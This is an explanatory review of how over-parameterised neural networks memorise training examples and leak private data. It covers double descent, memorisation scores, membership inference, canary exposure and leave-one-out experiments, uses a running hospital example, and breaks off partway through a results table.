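# Over-parameterised networks: excess capacity, memorisation of training examples and privacy leakage

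## What capacity, memorisation and privacy leakage mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs examples with known answers through the network, measures how far the outputs are from those answers (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Many modern networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, or at least enough to fit every example exactly. Such a network has room to store individual examples as well as the general pattern. If it stores individual examples, an outsider with access to the network may be able to work out who or what was in the training data.

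A hospital might train a network on 4,000 patient records to predict who will return within thirty days of discharge. Each record holds a patient's age, diagnoses and blood results, and whether they returned in that time. The network could learn a rule, such as that older patients with heart failure tend to return, or something closer to a lookup table that links each patient's exact blood results to that patient's outcome. Either way it gets all 4,000 answers right, but only the rule helps it predict outcomes for new patients.

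### Fit, error and capacity

To tell the two apart, the hospital holds back another 1,000 records. The share of wrong answers on the 4,000 training records is the training error, and the share on the held-back records is the test error. Suppose the network is 99% accurate on the training records and 81% accurate on the held-back ones. The difference, 18 percentage points, is the generalisation gap. A network interpolates the data if it fits every training record exactly, including those where a clerk typed in the wrong outcome.

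Regularisation means anything in training that limits how closely the model fits its data, such as stopping early or penalising large weights. It can discourage complex solutions without ruling them out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a polynomial with many terms, where the higher-order terms carry heavier penalties. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line, although the model could have produced a far more contorted one.

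Representational capacity is the set of functions that a network could express with some setting of its parameters. Training may never find most of those settings, so Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, defined effective capacity as the set of functions that a given architecture and training procedure can reach on some dataset. The hospital can therefore reduce effective capacity without removing any parameters by making five passes through the records instead of five hundred. Ordinary training doesn't keep effective capacity small enough to rule out wholesale memorisation, since the same procedures that work on real data can also fit labels assigned at random.

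### The classical expectation, and double descent

Classical statistics splits a model's avoidable error into bias and variance. Bias is error from a model being too rigid to follow the true pattern. Variance is error from a model being so flexible that training it on a different sample of patients would noticeably change it. As capacity grows, bias falls and variance rises, so test error falls and then rises in a U shape. Beyond the lowest point the model overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of the sample at the expense of new cases. On this view, a network with enough capacity to memorise every training record should predict new cases badly.

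Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the textbook U-shaped curve of test error to larger models. They trained a simple two-layer model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, with increasing numbers of features. Test error followed the U, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the training set. At that size, called the interpolation threshold, the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, test error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U, a pattern called double descent.

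They found a similar curve for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. Its threshold was at about 40,000 parameters because the network had ten outputs to fit for each image, one per digit. By the same calculation, the hospital's yes-or-no network would reach its threshold near 4,000 parameters, which is very small by current standards.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) reproduced the effect in modern image and translation networks. Their intuition is that at the threshold effectively only one model fits the data, and fitting every error in the data distorts it. Far beyond the threshold many models fit, and training tends to find one that fits the errors while preserving the overall pattern. They also measured capacity by the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, instead of by parameter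 count. Longer training raises this number, so test error can fall, rise and fall again while a single network trains. For some translation models, training on 4.5 times as many sentences gave worse results, because the extra sentences moved the threshold up to the model's size.

The double-descent peak is strongest when some training labels are wrong. On one standard image dataset with clean labels, Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau. Early stopping tends to remove the peak, and according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. Double descent is also consistent with splitting error into bias and variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that variance rises near the threshold where a model can just fit its training data and can then fall, though this doesn't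 guarantee that a larger model always does better. Double descent does refute the claim that test error must keep rising past that threshold. For privacy, this means that good test accuracy is no evidence that a network has stored none of its training examples.

The second descent helps image generators much less. A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by removing noise from noisy ones, and it trains on each picture many times with different noise, often around 2,000 times. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) combined a solvable mathematical model with networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on 512 to 8,192 small photographs of faces. In the mathematical model, test error starts to rise once the model's size is comparable to the number of photographs, and it peaks when the size is comparable to that number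 times the number of noisy copies of each. Past the peak, the error drops but settles above its earlier minimum, because unregularised training pushes the model towards reproducing the photographs. With early stopping, though, the large networks beat unregularised networks of any size.

### Three things called memorisation

In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers' definitions of "memorisation" and found them inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Three senses matter most.

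Label memorisation is predicting an example's label correctly only because that example was in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a number, the memorisation score. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and the example i with input x and label y:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[a model trained by A on S predicts y for x] − Pr[a model trained by A on S without i predicts y for x]

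The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose one of the hospital's patients is a 34-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder who came back after nine days. The hospital trains many networks on all 4,000 records, and 95% of them predict the return. It then trains many more without that patient's record, and 10% of those predict it. The score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score passes some fixed level, such as 0.5. A typical heart-failure patient might score 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01, because the networks can learn to predict that patient's outcome from the other records.

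Feldman also showed that the average score equals the generalisation gap, in expectation over datasets, so the hospital's 18-point gap suggests an average score of about 0.18. That could mean 720 patients with a score of 1 and the rest at 0, or all 4,000 at 0.18, which is a large difference for the individual patient. This is one reason why Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, reject the older practice of equating memorisation with overfitting. A high score also doesn't identify its cause, because a rare disease and a typing error can produce the same score.

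Data memorisation is storing information about the content of training examples beyond what the general pattern requires. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, distinguished it from label memorisation. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measure it in bits, as the information the model holds about its training records minus the information it holds about the population they came from. If a statistician already knew everything about how patients in general fare, anything they could still learn about the 4,000 training patients by inspecting the network, such as someone's exact potassium reading, would be data memorisation.

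Verbatim memorisation is data memorisation strong enough that the model can reproduce a training example word for word. Studies of language models mostly use this sense, because leave-one-out scores would require training hundreds or thousands of models. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a widely used test. The model receives the k tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before a string in the training data, then picks the most likely next token at each step. If it reproduces the string exactly, the string is extractable with k tokens of context. For example, a phone number in the training data is extractable if the model completes the preceding words "My phone number is" with the right digits.

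A model can memorise a record in one of these three senses but not in another. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar stored record and copies its answer, keeps every record whole, so its data memorisation is total. Yet the heart-failure patient would still score near zero on it, because if that patient's record were removed, another patient's would supply the same answer. Conversely, a network might memorise the 34-year-old's outcome while storing almost nothing about the blood results. And if every discharge letter contains the same consent paragraph, a language model may reproduce it word for word, even though removing any one discharge letter from the training data would change nothing.

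Studies of memorisation that seem to conflict often measure different things. Arpit and colleagues defined memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, found that networks behave differently on real images, and concluded that they do not just memorise real data. Feldman concluded that accurate learning requires memorising labels when the data contain many rare types of example. Both conclusions can be true, because a network can learn common patterns first and still need to memorise the labels of rare examples.

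### From memorisation to leakage

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training set. The simplest attack classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold, on the assumption that the loss is lower on records the network trained on. Some records are easy for any model, so stronger attacks subtract a reference model's loss on the same record (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*).

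Although the attacker here already holds the record, learning that it was in the training set can reveal something private. Suppose the hospital had trained its network only on patients of its HIV clinic. An employer who has someone's age and blood results from an insurance form could then learn the diagnosis by establishing that the record was used in training, without extracting any of the record's content from the network.

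Extraction means recovering training content from a model's outputs. Reproducing a training text does not by itself demonstrate extraction, because a capable chatbot will repeat any sentence on request and short phrases are often predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training texts with similar texts that the model never saw. The language model OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia passages in its training data, but it also completed endings from unseen passages about 24% as often, so that share of its successes reflects prediction and is not evidence of memorisation. A model can also memorise text that cannot feasibly be extracted. For books and the model Llama 3.1 70B, they found that a passage can have a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ and still be more likely than it would be if the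 model had not memorised it. No feasible number of queries would produce such a passage.

Reconstruction means recovering training inputs from a model's parameters, which requires a copy of the network, not just the ability to query it. But Brown and colleagues also use "data reconstruction" for an attack that only queried simple classifiers they had trained on synthetic data. The attack searched for the inputs that the classifier assigned to a chosen class with the highest probability, and it recovered examples that were the only ones of their class.

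### How to score an attack

A membership attack can miss members or wrongly flag non-members, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Membership advantage is the first rate minus the second. If an attack flags 600 of 1,000 members and 400 of 1,000 non-members, its advantage is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Flagging by coin toss gives an advantage of zero on average.

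The memorisation score of a record equals the advantage of a simple membership attack on it. An attacker who knows the 34-year-old's true outcome can guess "member" whenever the network predicts that outcome correctly. The guess is right with probability 0.95 if the record was in the training set, and wrong with probability 0.10 if it was not. The attacker's advantage on this record is therefore 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, the same as the memorisation score.

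An attack can have a low average advantage and still reveal a few people's membership with high confidence. Suppose an attack flags 10 of the 1,000 members and 1 of the 1,000 non-members. Its advantage is only 0.009, but 10 of its 11 flags are correct, compared with 60% for the attack above. Researchers therefore report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which here is 1% at 0.1%. A low false positive rate matters even more when non-members greatly outnumber members. With 100,000 non-members instead of 1,000, the attack with the advantage of 0.20 would wrongly flag 40,000 people to find 600 members.

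### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm, and it limits every attack at once, including attacks nobody has thought of. An algorithm A has it, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible trained models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ

δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1 and δ near zero, including one patient's record can make any outcome of training at most about 2.7 times as likely. An attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% then has a true positive rate of at most about 0.27%. If such an algorithm predicts the 34-year-old's outcome correctly 95% of the time with the record, it must be correct at least 86% of the time without it, so a score of 0.85 is impossible. The guarantee does not cover facts about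 people in general. If the network reveals that heart-failure patients often return, it becomes easier to guess whether a particular heart-failure patient will return, whether or not that patient's record was used. Algorithms that meet the definition usually add random noise during training, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

### The questions for the evidence

Before releasing its network, the hospital would want to know four things. The first is whether capacity causes memorisation. Larger networks may memorise more because of their size, or because engineers also train them for longer and on other data. The second is whether memorisation causes leakage. A memorised label gives useful evidence to an attacker who already knows that label, but a network may never output a sentence it has stored. The third is whether accuracy requires memorisation. If it does, a hospital that forbids memorisation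 will get more predictions wrong, probably for its most unusual patients. The fourth is whether a network needs spare capacity to memorise unusual cases while still predicting well for everyone else, or whether a much smaller network could do both.

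## Experiments with random labels and planted data

Training a network on data with no general pattern to learn is the most direct way to find out how much it can store, because the network can fit such data only by storing each answer individually.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on the public datasets CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The hospital could run the same test by replacing each patient's outcome with a coin toss and training its network to predict the tosses.

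On CIFAR-10, a small Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of the training. Training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

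These networks memorised the labels in Feldman's sense. A network trained without a given image would predict its random label about one time in ten, so the memorisation score is about 0.9. This takes little storage per image, because a random choice among ten labels carries about 3.3 bits. All 50,000 labels come to about 166,000 bits, and the network has 1.65 million parameters. The network has to store enough about each photograph to tell it from the others, which is far less than the photograph itself.

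Regularisation made surprisingly little difference. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels when trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels once Zhang and colleagues added weight decay. On the true labels, removing all regularisation cut Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.84% to 59.80% on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop is large, but random guessing would score 0.1%, so regularisation can't be the main reason the network works on new images.

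The experiment also undercut the standard theoretical explanations of why trained models work on new data. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random labels, and VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Uniform stability measures how little replacing one training example changes the trained model. None of these depends on whether the labels are true. A guarantee based on them must therefore also hold for the random labels, where the generalisation gap was 90 points, so it can't explain the 14-point gap on the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws the same conclusion about effective capacity, because training error on the random labels would have been high if training could reach only simple functions. The experiment is still consistent with a softer preference for simple functions,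 like the one Wilson described, since no simple function fits random labels.

### Patterns first, then noise

A network that can memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels may also fit real data by memorising it. Arpit and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing networks trained on real images with networks trained on random labels or random pixels.

Arpit et al. (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting points, for one pass through the data each time, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real data, it got many images right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, which suggests that some images fit shared patterns and others don't. With random pixels, error rates varied between images no more than chance would produce. They also measured how much a small change to each training image would alter the loss later in training. Only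 a few images had a large effect with real data, while almost all of them did with random data.

When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues also measured the share of images whose predicted class would flip after a change too small for a person to notice. This share rose sharply as the network began to fit the random labels.

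Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, saw the two phases inside single networks. They shuffled the labels of half the images in CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Before the networks learned the shuffled labels, they assigned many of those images to their correct class, even though they were being trained to predict the wrong one. Memorisation came later and mostly in the last layers, while the early layers barely changed. Resetting the last few layers to their values from earlier in training restored accuracy on new images.

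Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could hinder the fitting of random labels without hurting accuracy on real images. They tried several regularisers at many strengths, and dropout worked best, especially in combination with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose ImageNet network fitted most of its random labels with dropout on. Zhang and colleagues used one standard setting, while Arpit and colleagues tried dropout rates up to 0.9 and describe the effect as slowing memorisation. Given enough time, a network with mild dropout may still fit all the random labels.

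Arpit and colleagues' most important result on spare capacity came from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On clean data, a network with 4,096 units in each hidden layer was already close to its best validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out images). When they replaced part of the training set with noise, reaching the best validation accuracy required a larger network, whereas classical theory would recommend a smaller one. They hypothesise that the extra capacity lets the network fit the noise without interfering with what it learns from the real images.

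This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because validation accuracy doesn't show where or how a network stores the noise. On CIFAR-10 the same trend appeared for random pixels but not for random labels, which are closer to the hospital's problem of mistyped outcomes. The hypothesis does agree with Nakkiran and colleagues' account of double descent.

### How much capacity, and how much training

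Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples, each described by d numbers. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training finds such a fit. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 240 networks on CIFAR-10 images with true labels, random labels or random pixels, using between 3,125 and 50,000 images and eight network widths.

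The width a network needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4. Doubling the number of images therefore required a network about 1.3 times as wide, with about 74% more parameters, since the parameter count grows with roughly the square of the width. The exponent was lower for true labels, at 0.2 to 0.4 under the same training settings, and higher for random pixels, at 0.5 to 0.7. The gap between true and random labels is smaller than one might expect if networks learned real data from patterns alone.

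Training time gave a stranger result. For a fairly wide network, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images followed

passes ≈ a + b/n

with a of about 34.7 for random labels and 10.3 for true labels, and b of about 75,000 for both. By this formula the network needs just under 60 passes to fit 3,125 randomly labelled images, but only about 36 to fit 50,000. Each image needs fewer repetitions when the network is also learning 46,875 other arbitrary labels. The value of b looks like a fixed start-up cost of about 700 parameter updates, which a larger dataset gets through in fewer passes. That can't be the whole explanation, because random labels showed the same decline when Attri and Guth scaled the batch size and learning rate with the dataset to keep the number of updates per pass constant.

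Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite. When the data contained noise, adding examples made training take many more passes. The two studies used different kinds of network, and Arpit and colleagues counted passes until the network fitted every example, rather than 95% of them. Adding examples may slow training only when a network is near the limit of its capacity. Neither study tested that explanation directly, and Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once.

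Attri and Guth also tested networks trained on random labels with images they had not seen. They trained 20 networks on the same random labels, varying only the starting parameters. All 20 agreed on the training images. On new images each became very confident, but they disagreed with one another, whereas networks trained on true labels mostly agreed. Gu and Tresp (2019) had reached a similar conclusion in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*. They generated images that strongly activated one network's classes, showed them to other networks, and found close agreement after training on true labels but not on random ones. The disagreement on new images counts against the view that a memorising network is a lookup table. If every network copied the label of the nearest training image, using the same measure of distance, they would all give the same answers.

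### Random labels as a probe of ordinary training

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so training on random labels doesn't show how much a network memorises during ordinary learning. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained an image network on ImageNet's true labels and gave each image a second label, chosen at random from 100,000. An extra output layer, called a head, learned to predict the random label from the network's internal representation of the image. Training on the random labels changed only the head, so the rest of the network learned only from the true labels.

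By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same head failed when Becker and colleagues attached it to an untrained network, so training on true labels had made the images easier to tell apart. With a different network on CIFAR-100, the share of random labels predicted correctly rose with width until it reached 100%. This is good evidence that wider networks retain more detail about individual images when trained normally, but weaker evidence that they store the training images. A head can fit random labels whenever the representation separates the images finely enough, and a network might separate images it wasn't trained on just as finely.

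The results also don't match other measures of memorisation. Across CIFAR-100 images, their correlation with Feldman's memorisation scores was only 0.08. Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score misses images the network has stored when the training set also contains near-duplicates of them.

They then added a penalty that made the random labels harder to predict. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100 it fell. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the network could no longer learn classes that had fewer than 80 training images. After training with the penalty, a fresh head recovered only 14.65% of the random labels, yet the accuracy of a membership inference attack fell only from 64.27% to 62.27%, where guessing would score 50%. Either the attack mostly exploits information other than what lets a head predict random labels, or the penalty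 moved some of that information to where the head could not recover it. The second explanation fits Becker and colleagues' finding that penalising the last layer increased the random-label accuracy of heads on earlier layers.

### Hiding data in spare capacity

An attacker can also use a network's spare capacity to steal training data. Suppose a hospital buys training code from an outside company and runs it on its own secure computers. The company never sees the records, and the code can't send anything out, but the company can examine the network once the hospital publishes it. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) showed in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* how such a company could recover training data from the published network.

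If the company can download the network, it can hide data in the parameters. Song and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier whose parameters were 32-bit numbers. Predictions hardly depended on the lowest bits, so they overwrote the lowest 18 bits of each parameter with compressed, encrypted training images, about 8.3 million bits in all. Test accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points. This shows how much spare room the parameters have, although the network did not learn the data hidden this way.

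If the company can only query the network, it can instead exploit the network's ability to fit random labels. The dishonest code adds made-up inputs to the training set, with labels that encode the secret data bit by bit. The network memorises these labels while learning its real task. After training, the company regenerates the same inputs, submits them, and decodes the data from the answers. With 170,000 made-up inputs, three times the number of real ones, Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces from a network that only classified faces as male or female. Its accuracy fell by half a point to 96.94%. A network that had to recognise over 500 people lost more accuracy, 2.62 points with as many made-up inputs as real images and 3.72 points with twice as many.

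They also varied the network's size. With 11,000 made-up inputs, small and large networks had similar accuracy on the real task, but the small ones reproduced the hidden labels much less accurately. This is fairly clean evidence that parameters the main task doesn't need can hold other information. A hospital comparing the networks by test accuracy wouldn't notice the difference. But someone filled the spare capacity deliberately here, so the experiment doesn't show whether honest training would store anything private in it.

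### Planted secrets under honest training

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) inserted a "canary", such as the sentence "The random number is 281265017", into the training text of a language model, and trained the model in the usual way. Learning the number can't help the model predict any other text, so any trace of it in the model is unintended memorisation.

To measure the trace, they compared the canary with all the other numbers they could have inserted. If R is the set of possible secrets, and the model's probabilities put the true one at a certain rank among them, then

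exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so exposure reaches its maximum of about 30 when the model ranks the true number first. If the true number ranks 1,000th, exposure is about 20. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies the exposure measure to models that predict people's movements, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models, where it can detect slight memorisation even if the model never outputs the secret.

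In the first experiment, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news. They trained a model with about 600,000 parameters and stopped when its error on held-out text was lowest. The model completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits.

The memorisation didn't depend on overtraining. When the model was trained on a small sample of the text, its error on held-out text reached its minimum after ten passes and then rose. Exposure rose quickly until the tenth pass and then stopped rising, so the model memorised the canary while it was still improving at its task. Weight decay didn't change exposure, and neither did dropout at rates that preserved accuracy. Dropout had slowed the fitting of random labels for Arpit and colleagues, but a network that has difficulty storing 50,000 arbitrary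 labels may still easily store one nine-digit number.

The experiment also weakens the claim that memorisation requires a network large enough to hold its whole training set. Carlini and colleagues rounded each parameter to one of 256 values, which shrank the model to about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 1.7 megabytes for the compressed text. The canary was still the most likely number. Network size did affect exposure, which rose from 9.9 with 50 units to 35.4 with 250 at a batch size of 128. (Values above 30 are possible because they estimated exposure from a fitted curve.) Larger batches also tended to raise exposure, and at some batch sizes it peaked at an intermediate width. They matched accuracy only among networks of the same size, so part of the increase with size may come from larger networks being better trained in general.

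The amount of other training data mattered at least as much. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests the next words of an email. The model had millions of parameters and was trained on billions of sequences. A canary inserted once showed almost no sign of being memorised, and even one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which was too low for the canary to be extracted.

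High exposure predicted extraction in tests on the small model, where the search algorithm always recovered the canary when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The researchers also tried the algorithm on unplanted secrets in emails between Enron employees, which a US regulator had made public. They trained a separate model on each of several employees' emails and extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the planted-secret results carry over to natural data, but it comes from small models, each trained on a few megabytes.

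Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, asked the same question about image classifiers. Their motivating example was a hospital that removes patients' names from X-rays before training but misses one. To simulate this, they put a small letter "A", five pixels square, in the corner of a single training image. They then used images from a different dataset to test whether the trained network reacted more strongly to the "A" than to random patches. Eight of the 15 networks trained with one marked digit did, compared with none of the 15 trained on clean digits. This happened even though they stopped training when validation error was lowest.

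Dropout, batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network) and training on altered copies of the images did not remove the effect, and often strengthened it. Altered copies may strengthen it because they repeat the "A". However, the effect was often tiny, and the averages include only the networks where it appeared. An attacker would also have to know the mark in advance to look for it, so the result is closer to membership inference than to extraction.

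### The limit of planted data

In all the planted-data experiments, the researchers knew what there was to store because they had put it there. The evidence is clean because general knowledge can't predict a coin toss or a random nine-digit number, but most real training data isn't like this. A patient's outcome depends partly on patterns the network can learn from other patients and partly on that patient's own circumstances, and a correct prediction could come from either learning those patterns or memorising the patient's outcome. If the hospital's network can fit 4,000 coin tosses, it has the capacity to store all 4,000 real outcomes, but it might store 50 of them or 3,000. To find out, the hospital would have to estimate its patients' memorisation scores.

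## Experiments that leave examples out

The direct way to estimate a patient's memorisation score is to delete that patient's record, retrain the network and check whether it still predicts the outcome. Because training is random, the hospital would have to retrain about 100 times for each patient to estimate the score to within roughly 0.1. That means about 400,000 networks for 4,000 patients, or about five million for a dataset of 50,000 images.

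### Reusing every network for every example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this cost by leaving out many examples at once. Applied to the hospital, their method works like this:

1. Draw 2,000 random subsets of the records, each containing 70% of them, or 2,800 patients.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. Take the 34-year-old with the metabolic disorder. About 1,400 of the networks had this patient's record in their training data, and about 600 did not.
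4. Find the share of the 1,400 that predict this patient's outcome correctly, and subtract the share of the 600 that do.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other patient, using the same 2,000 networks.

Step 5 reduces the number of networks to train because each network omits 1,200 patients and provides evidence about all of them, whereas a network trained without one patient provides evidence about that patient alone. The number needed therefore depends on how precise the scores must be, not on the size of the dataset. Feldman and Zhang's error bound implies that 2,000 networks give every score a standard error below 0.05.

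Training each network on 70% of the examples is a compromise. Larger subsets would be closer to the full dataset, but fewer networks would then omit any given example. The estimates also differ slightly from true leave-one-out scores. Suppose two training images are nearly identical, and a network can classify them only if it has trained on at least one. Deleting one image from the full dataset changes nothing because the network still trains on the other, so the true score is 0. In the 70% design, the second image is also missing from about 30% of the subsets that omit the first, so the estimated score is about 0.3. This partly answers Becker and colleagues' objection that Feldman's score misses images with near-duplicates, but it also makes some images look more memorised than they would be in a network trained on everything.

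### What image classifiers memorise

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Images with memorisation scores near 0 were clear, typical pictures of their class, while those with scores near 1 were odd, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or some 410,000, scored at least 0.3. Memorisation was much rarer on MNIST, where each class has thousands of similar digits.

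On ImageNet, retraining without the memorised images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of images were removed at random.

That difference of 0.8 points is good evidence that the memorised images aren't mostly mislabelled. If they were, deleting them should have reduced accuracy less than deleting random images, and might even have increased it. But the difference is weak evidence that memorising the labels improves accuracy. Deleting an image removes everything the network learned from it, including shapes and textures that help with other images. A training method that learned from those 410,000 images without fitting all their labels might have been just as accurate.

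Feldman and Zhang defined the influence of a training image on a test image as the chance that a network classifies the test image correctly when the training image is in its training set, minus the chance when that image is left out. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15, meaning that including it raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

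On ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, which contained 1,462 different test images (2.92% of the test set). Of those test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs, covering 8.88% of the test set. Feldman's long-tail theory predicts pairs like these, because a rare type of image may have only one example in the training data.

Feldman and Zhang then deleted the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 test images in the pairs accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost, and accuracy on them fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This is much harder to explain by a loss of general features, which would have lowered accuracy across the whole test set.

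The 2.54-point drop in accuracy probably overstates how much these images help. Feldman and Zhang chose them because they helped on this particular test set, so deleting them should lower accuracy less on a fresh one. Also, the pairs with influence above 0.4, a little under 20% of the total, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same shoot. The same effect would appear in hospital data if one of a patient's two admissions were in the training set and the other in the test set. Memorising the first would raise test accuracy without improving predictions for new patients.

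Memorisation scores don't depend much on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, four architectures memorised similar sets of images, and the differences between the sets tracked differences in accuracy. The scores depend more on which layers are retrained. To save time, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then kept its earlier layers fixed and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks, because the earlier layers had already learned from the images left out of the final layer's training. Stephenson and colleagues found memorisation in the last few layers, which is compatible with this result as long as the memorisation isn't confined to the final layer.

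### The same test on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks. In one of them, SST-2, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For this task, Zheng and Jiang fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, on 6,920 sentences.

The scores come from an influence function, a formula that estimates how the model's probability for an example's correct label would change if that example counted slightly less in training. This avoids retraining thousands of models. The scores are rates of change, with values as high as 23, so they can be used to rank examples but aren't comparable to Feldman and Zhang's scores, which are differences between two probabilities.

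The ranking looks sensible. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative reviews were positive, but in the most memorised tenth of negative reviews it was 36%. Those reviews often praised a film's premise before condemning the film. Removing the most memorised 30% of all training sentences lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The SST-2 test set has only 1,821 sentences, so the difference is about 13 sentences. Memorised examples also mattered more than random ones on the other two tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, each task used a single type of model, which had learned most of its English beforehand.

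### Whether larger classifiers memorise more

Feldman and Zhang's experiments mostly used networks of one size. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (2023), Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues applied the same estimator to networks with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100 and to the MobileNet family on ImageNet. They trained 400 networks of each size, again on random 70% subsets of the training data.

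On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Small networks can't fit all their training images, so extra layers mainly help them do that at first. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, accuracy on left-out images continues to improve, so the difference between the two shrinks. On ImageNet, the networks never fitted all the training images, and the average score rose with size throughout.

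The average score is the generalisation gap, so its fall on CIFAR-100 mostly shows that deeper networks predict new images better. But larger networks had more images with scores near 0 and also more with scores near 1.

Lukasik and colleagues summarise their result as most examples being memorised less by larger models, but their counts for CIFAR-100 don't support "most". They classified each image by how its score changed with depth, and ignored changes smaller than a tolerance:

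| Change in an image's score as networks get deeper | Share of images (tolerance 0.05) | Share of images (tolerance 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
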